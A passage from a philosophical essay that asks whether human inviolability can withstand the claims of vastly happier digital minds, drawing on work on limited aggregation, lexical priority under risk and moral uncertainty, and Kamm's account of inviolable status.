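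Many people will find that conclusion less troubling than the claim that enough happy hours would justify killing a thousand people, which gives them a reason to accept the break. This response also best fits the idea that each person has dignity, because it does not make a person's protection depend on how many others are in danger.

### Adding only claims of similar strength

A related proposal is about which people's claims we may add together when we cannot help everyone. *On Limited Aggregation* (Tomlin, 2017) describes the judgments behind it. Many people would save one person from death rather than any number from a mild headache, but they would let one person die to save enough people from paralysis. T. M. Scanlon explains the difference by saying that paralysis is serious enough to be "relevant" to death, while a headache is not.

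In *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, Voorhoeve (2014) turns this idea into a rule. A person's claim is stronger the more they would gain from our help and the worse off they are without it. A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim that competes with it. Among the claims that count, we should satisfy those with the greatest combined strength. Philosophers call this the Relevance View, and Mann (2026) has since developed and defended it as a middle ground between always adding claims and never adding them.

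The rule answers the sequence argument without placing a break between any two adjacent steps in the sequence. Under the rule, we might have to save ten people from severe impairment rather than one from death, and a hundred from mild impairment rather than those ten, yet save the one from death rather than any number from mild impairment. These choices aren't transitive. Tomlin thinks this is tolerable in a rule about whom to save, but a serious problem if we say that each outcome is *better* than the next.

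Tomlin's own objection concerns groups whose members have claims of different strengths. Suppose we can either save one person from death or save ten people from severe impairment, and the ten have the stronger case. Now add ten people with mild impairments to each group. If we compare every claim with the strongest claim on the other side, the new claims on the dying person's side count, because the strongest opposing claim is severe impairment, but those on the other side do not, because the strongest opposing claim is death. Adding the same claims to both sides can therefore reverse the decision.

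Limited aggregation protects the thousand people against a crowd of digital minds that each have little to gain. As Tomlin notes, a rule about whom to save does not imply that we may kill anyone, so the relevant case is the official who decides who gets the energy that the thousand need. Suppose a claim counts only if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest competing claim, ignoring for now how well off everyone is. Each human stands to lose forty good years, so a competing claim must be worth at least four. If 120,000 digital minds would each gain one happy year, none of their claims counts. The humans get the energy, even if the minds are copied until there are billions of them.

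Making each year happier does change the outcome. When *w* reaches 4, each digital mind's claim is just strong enough to count, and together these claims total 480,000 against the humans' 40,000, so the official must give the energy to the digital minds.

The rule does even worse if one mind runs 120,000 times as fast as a human and receives the whole gain. Even when *w* is 1, that mind's claim is 3,000 times as strong as any human's. The humans' claims are then too weak to count, so the official must give the mind the energy however many humans would die. The rule that stopped many small benefits from outweighing a death also stops many deaths from outweighing one enormous benefit. Voorhoeve's rule helps the humans by giving extra weight to people who are worse off, but a high enough *w* overcomes any finite weight.

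Shulman and Bostrom warn that super-beneficiaries could have stronger claims to scarce resources even if nobody violates anyone's rights. Limited aggregation supports that warning, so Mathers's distinction between one huge claim and many small ones matters a great deal.

A defender could replace the comparison between claims with a fixed threshold, so that claims to what someone needs to live and direct their own life always come before claims to anything more. A super-beneficiary that already has enough energy to live on would then have no claim that counts against the thousand, however much happier it could become. But the threshold works only because it makes needs strongly superior to further happiness, so the sequence argument applies to it too. One person with slightly less than they need would take priority over any number who have just enough.

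## Lexical priority when outcomes or moral theories are uncertain

Officials constantly approve policies that might kill someone, though few will ever decide whether to kill a thousand people for their energy. Suppose an upgrade to the electricity network would give digital minds 120,000 happy years but might kill one person by cutting off their electricity. If the death were certain and counted as a loss of dignity, strict priority would forbid the upgrade at every value of *w*. Its implications are less clear when the chance of a death is one in a thousand, or one in a hundred million.

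### Huemer's three options

Philosophers first raised this problem as an objection to absolute prohibitions. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Michael Smith and Frank Jackson (2006) imagine a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, who may or may not be endangering them on purpose. They ask how likely it must be that the skier is guilty before anyone may shoot, if killing an innocent person is always wrong.

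Huemer extends the problem to every view that gives one consideration lexical priority over another. He thinks a defender has three options.

- Any risk of a violation, however small, rules out an act.
- Only a certain violation rules out an act, so a large enough gain can justify any lower risk.
- A risk above some threshold rules out an act, while a large enough gain can justify a risk below it.

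If no risk is tolerable, almost everything is forbidden. Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. But no court can be completely sure of a defendant's guilt, so a court that tolerated no risk would never convict anyone. The official would have no permissible option either, because leaving the old network in place also carries some chance of a fatal power cut.

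If only certainty counts, almost nothing is forbidden. Even an official who orders a thousand killings can't be certain that anyone will die, since the order might never arrive. A high enough *w* would then justify giving the order, and the priority of dignity would make no practical difference.

A risk threshold looks more sensible. Suppose it is 1%, and two upgrades each carry an independent 0.9% risk of killing someone. If the gains are large enough, the official may carry out either upgrade whether or not the other goes ahead. But together the upgrades carry a risk of about 1.8% (1 − 0.991 × 0.991), which is over the threshold, so the official may not carry out both. This violates a principle that Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong": if each of two acts is right whether or not one does the other, it is right to do both.

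The same thing happens in reverse when dignity gives a reason to act. Imagine two safety devices, each with a 0.9% chance of saving a person whom the network would otherwise cut off. The money could instead make a great many people happier. Buying either device on its own is a mistake, because its chance of saving someone is below the threshold, yet the official must buy both because their combined chance is above it.

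### Attempts to rescue the threshold

A defender could say that the limit applies to the total risk, so that making one upgrade uses up most of the allowance for the other. Huemer replies that any large institution would soon use up its allowance. If a court convicts people only when the chance of innocence is 0.001%, a thousandth of the 1% threshold, the chance that it has punished someone innocent passes 1% after about a thousand convictions. After a million, it is practically certain to have done so. A limit on total risk would therefore forbid almost any system of criminal justice in a large society. If each jury counted only its own past verdicts, a defendant's fate could depend on how many people the same jurors had already convicted.

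The limit could instead apply to the risk that any one person faces. The two upgrades would then be permissible together if they endangered different people. But this makes killing too easy to justify when the victims are chosen at random. In Huemer's example, a soldier may not impose a risk above 10% on any innocent person. The soldier can end a war by shooting a man who has a 10.1% chance of being a non-combatant, or by destroying one of ten cities, each with a million innocent inhabitants. The rule forbids the shooting but allows the soldier to destroy a city, as long as a computer picks it at random.

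The official could also exploit this rule by choosing the thousand victims in a lottery of all eight billion humans, which would give each person a one-in-eight-million chance of being killed. Under the rule, a large enough gain would then justify a thousand certain deaths.

Another defence counts only intended harm, on the ground that people usually know what they intend. The official doesn't intend the upgrade to kill anyone, so the risk would not count as a possible violation. But people can intend to harm someone without knowing whether that person has the protected status. A judge who sentences a defendant may be punishing an innocent person, and an official who deletes a digital mind may be destroying someone with dignity. The defender still has to say how probable innocence or dignity must be for the act to count as a violation, and faces the same three options.

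Huemer concludes that we should give up lexical priority. If a violation has a finite weight *W*, a chance *p* of a violation has the weight *p* × *W*, and none of these paradoxes arises. That is a sensible way to treat risk, but a finite weight also means that a high enough *w* would justify killing the thousand people.

### Infinite losses and expected pairs

The standard way to evaluate a risky option is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results to get the option's expected value. On this approach, the simplest way to put dignity first is to treat a death as infinitely bad.

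Martin Smith uses a medical example to show the problem with treating a death as infinitely bad. A patient will die without treatment, and a doctor has three drugs that would cure the disease. Their chances of killing the patient are 20%, 1% and one in a hundred million. The doctor should obviously give the third. But infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity, so all three drugs have an expected value of minus infinity, and a doctor who is told to maximize expected value may give any of them.

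We can fix this by giving each outcome two scores, one for dignity and one for welfare, and taking the expected value of each separately. The drugs then have expected dignity scores of −0.2, −0.01 and −0.00000001, while giving no drug scores −1, so the doctor must give the safest drug.

Unfortunately, ranking options by these pairs still rules out the upgrade. The upgrade has a one-in-a-hundred-million risk of killing someone, so it scores −0.00000001 for dignity and 120,000 × *w* for welfare. Refusing carries no risk and scores zero for both, so it ranks higher at every value of *w*. By the same reasoning, it would be wrong to drive to the pharmacy for a friend's headache pills if the drive had that chance of killing someone. Welfare matters only when two options carry exactly the same expected loss of dignity, which hardly ever happens.

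### Ignoring improbable dangers

Many defences of lexical priority therefore let people ignore some risks. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) lists several such proposals, the earliest from 1989. *Kantian Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Bjorndahl, London and Zollman 2017) proposes that some risks to dignity are morally insignificant, so a Kantian can accept them for a material benefit. The main difficulty is specifying which risks are insignificant.

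In *Morality Under Risk*, Lee-Stronach (2018) first responds that Jackson and Smith's objection refutes only views that forbid certain kinds of act regardless of the alternatives. Someone who ranks dignity above welfare compares options, and so can choose the least bad of several risky ones.

His own model uses pairs, but before calculating the expected values it drops any possibility that is too improbable compared with the most probable one, for example if the odds between them are below 1 to 99. He imagines an official who can please passengers by raising the speed limit for self-driving cars, and who gives pedestrians' safety priority over passengers' pleasure.

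| Option | Chance that pedestrians are careless | Loss of safety if they are | Expected loss of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the limit | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 |
| Keep the limit | 45% | 2 | 0.9 |

Keeping the limit ranks higher on the pairs alone, even though raising it would almost certainly not reduce safety. If the official ignores the 0.1% chance that it would, raising the limit ranks highest.

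This solves the problem of tiny risks, but the official now chooses the option with the larger expected loss of safety, which is supposed to come first. Lee-Stronach argues that people with limited time and attention will serve their priorities better if they disregard far-fetched possibilities. The right cut-off is whichever would work best as a rule, so it varies with the stakes. Limited attention is a good reason not to investigate every conspiracy theory, but it doesn't justify ignoring a risk that the official has already measured, because under lexical priority welfare may only break ties. Lee-Stronach notes that agents who handle tiny probabilities better than we do might have no reason to ignore them.

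The rule also depends on how we describe the possibilities. If the official makes both upgrades, there is a 98.21% chance that nobody dies, a 0.89% chance that only the first upgrade kills someone, the same chance that only the second does, and a 0.01% chance that both do. Each fatal possibility is improbable enough to ignore, so the official may go ahead. But if we group them as "someone dies", their combined probability of 1.79% is too large to ignore.

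Lee-Stronach answers that a moral theory has to settle which description matters. A theory concerned with how fairly risk falls on particular people should list their risks separately, while one concerned with the total risk should group them. The official then gets a single answer, but only because the defender of dignity has taken on a further commitment about how to describe risks.

Martin Smith objects that describing the possibilities in more detail can always change which risks we may ignore. In an example adapted from his, 100 million pills look alike. Ten are poisoned, the rest cure headaches, and we may ignore any risk below one in 50 million. The chance of handing a friend a poisoned pill is one in 10 million, which is too large to ignore. But the chance of handing over any particular poisoned pill is one in 100 million. If we list the pills separately, we may ignore every poisoned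 one, but also every harmless one, which leaves no possibilities.

Lee-Stronach compares each possibility with the most probable one, so we can never ignore them all. But if we leave one possibility whole and divide the others finely enough, we can still make each of the others improbable enough to ignore.

### Dangers that would need explaining

Martin Smith thinks the fault lies in measuring risk only by probability. He proposes also measuring how abnormal an outcome would be, meaning how much explanation it would need if it happened. If a sober driver in a well-maintained car kills someone on a short trip, there must be an explanation, such as sudden brake failure. If someone takes a pill at random from the pile and it is poisoned, that needs no special explanation, because that pill was as likely to come up as any other. A person may therefore ignore the danger of the drive but not that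 of the pills, even if the two are equally probable. Probabilities still determine the expected value of whatever remains.

Finer descriptions no longer create a problem, because on Smith's measure "one of these things happens" is exactly as abnormal as the least abnormal of them. Listing the ten poisoned pills separately doesn't make them easier to ignore. Smith also proves that once a description is detailed enough, adding more detail makes no difference. The official could approve an upgrade that would kill someone only after an extraordinary series of faults, but could not ignore the deaths in a lottery, however many people held tickets.

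The model remains very strict about random dangers. If one pill in a billion were poisoned, it would be wrong to give someone a pill to cure a headache, or any number of headaches.

It can also be far too lenient. Suppose a transport policy leads to a billion short drives, each with a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of killing someone. The expected number of deaths is ten, and at least one is practically certain. But "at least one of these drives kills someone" is only as abnormal as the least abnormal of the crashes. So if each driver may ignore the chance of a fatal crash, the minister who approves the policy may ignore the chance that any of the drives is fatal. Smith admits that his model can classify highly probable outcomes as ignorable and finds this troubling. He suggests a more demanding cut-off when the stakes are high, but leaves a full treatment for later work.

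### A ceiling on the lesser value

In *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) argue that absolutists about value can answer their critics with orthodox expected utility theory. In a thesis, Lee-Stronach works out one way to do this without ignoring any probabilities. Saving a life is worth 10 units, and the total value of cured headaches never reaches 10. When outcomes are certain, saving the life always comes first. But a 1% chance of saving it is worth only 0.1, so curing ten thousand headaches, worth about 5, is better.

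To apply this to dignity, suppose the total value of digital happiness always stays below 10 and a killing counts as a loss of 1,000. Then no gain in happiness can justify a 1% or greater risk of killing, since the expected loss would be at least 10. Below 1%, the gain needed to justify a risk shrinks in proportion to the risk, so the protection weakens gradually. The threshold depends heavily on the numbers chosen. If a killing counted as a loss of only 10, enough happiness would justify any risk short of certainty.

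The two 0.9% upgrades no longer produce a paradox. A gain of 9.5 from the first outweighs its expected loss of 9. The second can then add less than 0.5 before the total reaches the ceiling, so it is no longer worth its own risk. This is an advantage, but it raises the question of which past gains count. If all of them do, happiness that people enjoyed centuries ago reduces the value of happiness today. If none do, an official can make a gain look larger by delivering it in instalments. Lee-Stronach suggests, only as a sketch, evaluating two decisions together when they involve claims that compete over time, for example when both would pass over the same person whose life is in danger.

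The ceiling still makes later happy years count for almost nothing. Barrington finds a related problem for value superiority in general. With modest further assumptions, value superiority conflicts with the principle that we can compare two outcomes without considering people the choice does not affect.

The table compares what each model implies about an upgrade with an enormous gain, assuming that refusing it carries no risk and that the official ought to choose the better option.

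| Model | Freak accident, one in 100 million | Random draw, one in 100 million | 2% chance of a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite loss | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Expected pairs | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Pairs without improbable outcomes (odds below 1 to 99) | Required | Required, if all harmless draws count as one possibility | Forbidden |
| Pairs without abnormal outcomes | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden, unless the death would be abnormal |
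| Ceiling of 10 on welfare, loss of 1,000 for a killing | Required | Required | Forbidden |

The fourth row is marked "permitted" because Martin Smith claims only that people may ignore abnormal dangers, and leaves open whether they may also take them into account. If they may, the upgrade is optional.

### If dignity only might come first

The official may also be unsure whether dignity has lexical priority. One approach treats this like uncertainty about facts. For each option, we multiply the value it has under each moral theory by our credence (degree of confidence) in that theory, then add the results. We choose the option with the highest total.

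Suppose the official is 99% confident in utilitarianism and 1% confident that dignity has lexical priority. Utilitarianism assigns no separate value to dignity, so killing the thousand people has an expected dignity score of 0.01 × −1,000, or −10, while refusing scores zero. The official must therefore refuse, whatever the value of *w*. If the 1% were one in a billion instead, the score would be −0.000001 and the official would still have to refuse.

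The reasoning behind this result, which defenders of dignity might welcome, also supports implausible conclusions. Someone with a tiny credence in Newman's view of sin, and none in any opposing lexical theory, would have to let millions starve rather than tell one lie. Or suppose the official also has a 2% credence that the happiness of superior beings has lexical priority over everything else. If the stakes are equal for the two lexical theories, the official must kill the thousand people despite being 97% confident that both theories are false, because ordinary moral views would have no influence on the decision.

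Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, calls this problem fanaticism and notes that the method inherits it from expected value theory. The problem can also arise without lexical priority. As *w* grows, even a small credence in utilitarianism can outweigh a large credence in a theory that gives dignity a finite weight. Shulman and Bostrom similarly mention that, depending on how we handle uncertainty about population ethics, the best choice may be to spend everything on creating super-beneficiaries, even if we think this is probably not the best use of resources.

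Ignoring small credences is one possible remedy, but it faces the same difficulty as ignoring small probabilities. An official with a 4% credence in lexical dignity might divide it equally among five versions that trace dignity to different sources. Each version would have a credence of 0.8%, so the official could ignore all five under a 1% cut-off.

Another remedy is to rescale the theories before combining them. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) discusses variance voting, which rescales theories so that the values each assigns to the options have the same spread. When there are only two options, every theory then has the same amount at stake, and the method selects the option favored by the theories with more total credence. An official with a 60% credence in lexical dignity would refuse to kill the thousand at any value of *w*, while one with a 40% credence in it and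 60% in utilitarianism would kill them if *w* exceeded one third.

Rescaling keeps a growing gain from determining the decision. But it also removes the distinctive feature of lexical priority, since a theory on which nothing could outweigh the killings is now overridden by any slightly more probable theory.

### Keeping 0.01% for humans

Partly as a hedge against moral error, Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries would get 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01%. A utilitarian should think this about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. From an ordinary human point of view, it might be at least 90% as good as giving humans everything, because digital minds would make the world astronomically rich.

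If we score the worst policy on each view as zero and the best as one, we can see how attractive the hedge is.

| Policy | Utilitarian score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Everything to humans | About 0 | 1 |
| Everything to super-beneficiaries | 1 | 0 |
| The compromise | 0.9999 | 0.9 |

For someone who divides their credence between these two views, the compromise has the highest expected score whenever their credence in utilitarianism is between about 9% and 99.99%. But this result depends on measuring each view's losses as fractions. In absolute terms, the more efficient super-beneficiaries become, the more happiness they lose to the human share. Without rescaling, a high enough *w* would make even that 0.01% too large a sacrifice.

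A defender of lexical dignity would judge the compromise first by whether it causes any loss of dignity, not by the human score of 0.9. If humans would lose only luxuries, the compromise ties with giving humans everything on dignity, and the happiness of digital minds makes it the better option. If the smaller share would cause even one loss of dignity, the compromise is worse.

Whether people could live on the share depends on how rich the world is. If total resources grew ten-thousandfold, 0.01% would equal everything that exists today. Before such growth, a share that small would mean famine. The official's energy supply can sustain a thousand people, so 0.01% of it would sustain a tenth of one person. To protect people during the transition, the compromise would need a guaranteed minimum as well as a percentage.

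A large enough share would keep people from dying because they can't afford energy or food. If humans owned it securely, they also wouldn't depend on what others chose to give them. But ownership is only as secure as the institutions that protect it. Shulman and Bostrom point out that democratic principles would entitle a large majority of digital minds to control property law and transfer payments. That majority could vote to take the human share away.

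Shulman and Bostrom consider two safeguards. People could create a large majority of happy digital minds that want to preserve the arrangement, or require anyone who makes copies of themselves to share their voting power with the copies. Both may work, but if digital minds have dignity, designing them to uphold human privileges needs a separate justification. They suggest asking whether we would accept similar measures for non-digital minds in similar circumstances.

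They also compare the human share with the support that societies give to costly minorities, including elderly people, disabled people and white rhinos. A defender of dignity will see an important difference between these cases, since elderly people can demand support as a right, whereas rhinos survive because humans want to keep them. Humans in the rhinos' position could live long, comfortable lives but have no say in how others treated them.

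A share for humanity also does not guarantee anything to any individual human. If the official killed the thousand people and divided their resources among the remaining humans, humanity would still have its 0.01%.

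## Inviolability as a status rather than an amount of value

A right not to be killed would protect the thousand people as individuals. Many people think each of them has such a right, and that it holds even against someone trying to prevent other killings, but it is surprisingly hard to explain why.

Burri (2016), in *Personal sovereignty and our moral rights to non-interference*, describes a standard case. A killer has tied five people to a track and sent a runaway trolley towards them. You are on a bridge next to a very large man, and you can stop the trolley only by pushing him in front of it, which will kill him. Most people think you may not push him. But if the reason he has a right not to be killed is that killings are bad, it seems you should push him, since one killing is less bad than five. Nozick drew attention to this problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, and philosophers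 now call it the paradox of deontology. By the same reasoning, strict lexical priority required killing a thousand people to prevent 5,000 killings.

### Kamm's answer

Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel tried to solve the problem by pointing out that if you push the man, you are the one who kills. In *Frances Kamm*, an interview by Voorhoeve (2009), the philosopher Frances Kamm explains that this didn't satisfy her because all the killings might be your own, as with the official's automatic system. If you had planted a bomb that would kill five people, it would still seem wrong to stop it by killing a sixth person.

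Voorhoeve suggests that people might value respect for rights as they value friendship, without trying to maximize it. Kamm replies that rights are different, because if we can protect either one person or five others from having their rights violated, without mistreating anyone ourselves, we should protect the five. So the number of violations matters, and we still need to know why we may not reduce it by pushing the man.

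Kamm's own explanation starts with the potential victims. A person's moral status consists partly in what others may do to them, and a person is more inviolable if there are fewer circumstances in which others may harm them without their consent. If you may push the man to save the five, you may do the same to anyone, including each of the five. All six people are therefore less inviolable than they would be if pushing him were wrong.

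A rule can raise the status of five people who will die because of it, since inviolability depends on what others may do to people, not on what actually happens to them. The killer disregards the five people's status without lowering it, because it remains wrong to kill them. In *Non-consequentialism, the person as an end-in-itself, and the significance of status*, Kamm (1992) writes that "the permission, not any actual violation" would make people less inviolable. Burri compares the rule against pushing the man to a rule against cheating in an exam, which doesn't imply that it was all right not to study.

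Kamm says she does not know what makes people inviolable, though she suspects it has something to do with their being rational. Burri relies on Warren Quinn's argument that a person's body and mind are parts of that person, so it is fitting that the person has the main say over what others do with them. If morality let us kill people whenever this was best overall, it would treat each person as "a cell in the collective whole".

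### Nagel's version and his worry

Nagel later defended a similar view in *Personal Rights and Public Space* (1995), arguing that rights give every member of the moral community a status that does not depend on costs and benefits, so nobody may sacrifice an individual for a collective good or to prevent a larger harm. In *The value of inviolability* (2008), he adds that such rights have some claim to priority over the general welfare, even when weighing the two would not justify it.

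Nagel thinks that it is bad in itself to be someone whom others may permissibly harm, apart from the badness of any actual harm. If so, it is better for people to have rights against such harm, even if the rights do not reduce the number of people who suffer it. But he is uneasy about inferring from this that people have these rights. We can't show that there is an afterlife, for example, by pointing out how good it would be. He thinks the inference might still be acceptable in ethics, where the conclusion is a moral one and not an ordinary matter of fact.

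Even if we can infer that morality is a certain way because it would be better if it were, this inference may not favour dignity. An advocate for digital minds could argue that it would be better for those minds if morality gave their happiness enough weight to justify killing humans, and infer that it does. We would then have to decide which of the two moralities would be better, and people who disagree about whether the killing is justified will probably disagree about that too.

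Kamm does not need the inference, because she denies that people can make themselves inviolable. Voorhoeve asks her about diverting a trolley from five people onto a side track, where it will kill one. If inviolability is so valuable, he asks, why not say that this is wrong too, and give everyone an even higher status? Kamm replies that "given what we are, we either have it or we don't". Evidence that people are inviolable has to come from our judgments about particular cases, and from a plausible idea of what persons are that explains those judgments.

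### Why more happiness does not compensate

If the official kills the thousand people, digital minds gain 120,000 × *w* in welfare. This gain doesn't make anyone more inviolable, because it doesn't change what others may do to them. If it is permissible to kill the thousand when *w* is a billion, then every person is someone whom others may kill for enough happiness, even if nobody ever makes the trade. Raising *w* further makes digital minds happier without restoring people's inviolability.

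This account also avoids two awkward results of ranking dignity first. The official doesn't have to kill a thousand people to stop five other officials from killing 5,000, because refusing leaves everyone as inviolable as before. A government also doesn't have to take away everyone's comforts to prevent a single murder. It has a reason to prevent murders, but inviolability mainly limits what the government itself may do to people and doesn't put preventing murders ahead of every other aim.

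However, showing that happiness adds nothing to status does not show that status matters more. A utilitarian could say that a lower status would be worth accepting in return for a morality that permits enormous gains. The official cannot make that trade, since no act changes what is permissible, but we still have to decide whether people are inviolable even when the gain is that large. Bruns (2021) holds that people's moral standing has priority over what happens to them, which would settle the matter, but a utilitarian will want an argument for that priority.

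### Is it also a status to be worth saving?

Shelly Kagan objects that inviolability reduces what he calls "saveability": the more inviolable people are, the less others may do to save them. If you may not push a man off a bridge to save five other people, each of the five is someone others may not save in that way. Being someone others may do a great deal to save also seems to be a mark of high status.

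Kamm replies that saveability is a mark of status only if it belongs to people as individuals. If you should save the five because there are five of them, that doesn't show that any one of them has a higher status. You might give up a valuable jug to keep a large collection of knick-knacks without thinking highly of any single knick-knack. She suggests that a better test of a person's saveability is how large a loss, short of death, you would impose on one other person to save them.

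Voorhoeve answers that the number of knick-knacks it takes to outweigh the jug does reveal something about the value of each. Similarly, a person whom others may kill only to save more than twenty lives seems more inviolable than one whom they may kill to save two. Kamm responds by mentioning Judith Thomson's view that, when we consider overriding someone's right, we should compare that person's loss with the loss to each of the others separately, never with their combined loss.

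Thomson's method, like limited aggregation, would help the thousand people against a crowd of digital minds, but not against a single enormous mind with more to lose than any human. Kamm could add that nobody may kill one person to make another happier, no matter how much happier, but comparing their losses would not support this claim.

Woollard (2008), in *Intricate Ethics and Inviolability*, strengthens the objection by proposing a rule called Save. It forbids killing people or letting them die unless saving them would require too great a sacrifice from the agent, or the only alternatives are to kill or let die at least as many others of equal status. Save generally requires you to push the man off the bridge, since refusing lets five people die and pushing kills only one. But it still protects each person as an individual, and either everyone has this protection or no one does. Kamm therefore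 needs to explain why protection from harm reflects a person's worth better than protection from being left to die.

In a related objection, Michael Otsuka suggests that people may have more authority over their own lives if others may defend them by force, even at the expense of innocent bystanders. Burri replies by comparing people to states. A country under attack may fight the attacker, but it may not seize the resources of a neutral neighbour, because that would deny the neighbour's sovereignty. Similarly, allowing others to push the man would take away his authority over his own body. This shows that allowing such defence would not give people more sovereignty. But Burri accepts that people also need to survive in order to run their own lives, so she has to rely partly on the judgment that pushing the man is wrong.

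Saveability is less of a problem for the official than for the person on the bridge. The digital minds have other energy to live on, so the official does not have to kill anyone to save them. To defend the killing, one would have to extend Kagan's objection from being worth saving to being worth making happier. It is much harder to believe that people would have a higher status if others were allowed to kill to make them happier.

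### Does the argument assume its conclusion?

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that Kamm's account is incomplete because inviolability is only one of the things that determine moral status. People who were less inviolable might have an equally high status for some other reason. For example, if it were permissible to push the man, a requirement that everyone pay more attention to other people's needs might make up for the lost status.

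Kamm's defenders could reply that a person's worth depends on inviolability in particular, and that nothing else can make up for a lack of it. But Lippert-Rasmussen thinks this would beg the question, because someone who doubts that pushing the man is wrong has no reason to accept that a person's worth requires this specific protection. Binder (2015), in *The Coptown Case*, likewise denies that being inviolable gives people more dignity than having their welfare counted in the utilitarian sum.

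How much this matters depends on what Kamm's argument is supposed to show. Woollard distinguishes two possible conclusions. The stronger is that the idea of inviolability itself supports a rule against killing some people to save others. The weaker is that such a rule can be based on concern for victims without requiring us to minimize their number. She thinks Kamm establishes only the weaker one. That conclusion answers the paradox, but it gives a utilitarian no new reason to think it would be wrong for the official to kill the thousand. People who already think the killing is wrong can use it to explain why the size of the gain is irrelevant.

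### Could consequentialists count inviolability as a good?

Richardson (2008), in *Discerning Subordination and Inviolability*, raises two further difficulties. The status Kamm describes may seem to be simply "being protected from consequentialism", the view that whether an act is right depends only on how good its consequences are. And if inviolability is good, why can't consequentialists include it among the goods they promote?

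A theory that tells us to promote the good can count respect for rights as part of that good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* describes a "utilitarianism of rights", on which it is good in itself that nobody violates rights. But if we try to promote as much of that good as possible, we face the original paradox again, because pushing the man violates one right and prevents five violations.

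Counting inviolability itself doesn't work either, at least on an ordinary consequentialist theory. The thousand people are just as inviolable if the official kills them as if the official refuses, so inviolability cannot make either outcome better than the other. Richardson notes that some very abstract forms of consequentialism can take it into account. One way would be to give each agent their own ranking of outcomes, with "I kill an innocent person now" near the bottom of the official's. If that theory forbids the killing at every value of *w*, a defender of dignity has little reason to object to it.

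Kamm explains what inviolability protects people from by distinguishing between substituting one person for another and subordinating one to another. When you divert a trolley from five people onto a side track, their safety consists in the trolley no longer heading towards them, and this is what leads to the death of the person on the side track. You only substitute that person for the five. When you push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley, you subordinate him to the five, because his body is the means of saving them. Kamm thinks respect for persons is compatible with substitution but not with subordination.

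Kamm also counts a death as subordination if it is a direct side effect of the means to a good. This gives the thousand more protection than Finnis's rule, which may allow the official to cut off their energy because their deaths are unintended. On her view, diverting the energy is a means to the digital minds' happiness, and the deaths result directly from diverting it. The official therefore subordinates the thousand, even though the plan would work without their deaths.

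The exact boundary is less convincing. Kamm thinks it is permissible to drive five people to hospital if the car's vibrations will make rocks beside the road fall and kill a bystander, but wrong if the road is made of loose rocks that the car will dislodge and that will kill him. Woollard expects many readers to have no firm intuition about such cases. She also finds it unclear why a death should involve subordination when it is a direct side effect of the means but not when it is an indirect one.

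### How inviolable are people?

Hardly anyone thinks that people are completely inviolable. Burri considers it clearly permissible to step on someone's toes against their will to save five people from a murderer. Following Kamm, she explains this by pointing out that people are sentient as well as rational. Because they are rational, it matters what others may do to them, and because they are sentient, it matters what happens to them. Either consideration can prevail, depending on the case.

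McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, thinks most people would permit even killing an innocent person if it were the only way to prevent a very large number of murders. This view is a form of threshold deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results, but become permissible once enough is at stake.

If happiness counts towards the threshold, a large enough *w* will always reach that threshold, just as it overcomes any finite weight on human losses. If the official may kill people only when the gain in welfare is at least 1,000 times their loss, killing the thousand becomes permissible once *w* reaches about 333.

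Hurd (2018) reports in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* that the legal philosopher Larry Alexander worries that thresholds are arbitrary and that deontologists add them merely to avoid counterexamples. McMahan replies, in effect, that absolute prohibitions are arbitrary as well. If torture is absolutely forbidden, even the mildest act of torture is wrong whatever the consequences, while a slightly milder act that doesn't count as torture might be permissible to prevent a catastrophe. An absolute prohibition on killing has a similar problem, because some acts lead to a death just too indirectly to count as killing.

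The most promising response for a defender of dignity is that only harms comparable to death count towards the threshold. If the threshold is about a thousand lives, as in McMahan's example, an official might be allowed to kill one person to prevent a thousand murders, but never to make digital minds happier. Burri offers some support for such a rule. She thinks that inviolability can be weighed against the prevention of similar harms, but that it may "silence" other considerations when they are very different and no number of the smaller harms could outweigh the greater one. But again, small steps connect death to the loss of a little happiness, so the defender has to say where comparable harms end and accept a break there.

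### Beings with a higher status

A defender of dignity would face a different problem if digital minds were super-patients, meaning that they had a higher moral status than humans. Shulman and Bostrom mention that a super-patient's interests might count for more than a human's equally strong interests, or that others might owe it duties that nobody owes to humans.

Kagan's *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics* argues that beings can differ in status. The features that give a being moral standing come in degrees, and without some special explanation we should expect a being with more of them to count for more. Kagan uses this argument to explain why people count for more than other animals, but it also implies that there could be "superior beings" who count for more than people. He finds this humbling but not unacceptable. The argument also suggests that ordinary adults differ slightly in status,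 though Kagan is mostly content to treat those differences as too small to matter in practice.

If a super-patient's happiness counted ten times as much as a human's, the official's welfare threshold would fall from a *w* of about 333 to about 33, but this extra weight would make no difference if happiness did not count towards the threshold at all.

McMahan considers how inviolability might differ between us and "supra-persons", whose mental capacities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the most advanced animals, and who also live longer and are capable of greater well-being. Suppose we may kill one ordinary person only if doing so saves about a thousand others from murder. McMahan thinks it plausible that saving 950 or 900 supra-persons would be enough to justify killing one ordinary person, while killing one supra-person might require saving 1,100 or even 2,000 ordinary people.

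These differences are modest, but they could be much larger. McMahan observes that most people think it is permissible to kill a chimpanzee if its organs could save a human. If supra-persons stood as far above humans as people believe humans stand above chimpanzees, it might be permissible to kill a human to save just one of them. Shulman and Bostrom mention Nicholas Agar's view that the prospect of beings with stronger claims than ours gives humans a reason to oppose creating them.

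Allen Buchanan, whom McMahan quotes, doubts that improving the capacities that make someone a person would give them a higher status. Some people are already much more rational than others, yet we regard them all as equals. On his view, personhood is a threshold, and a being far above it has the same status as one just above it.

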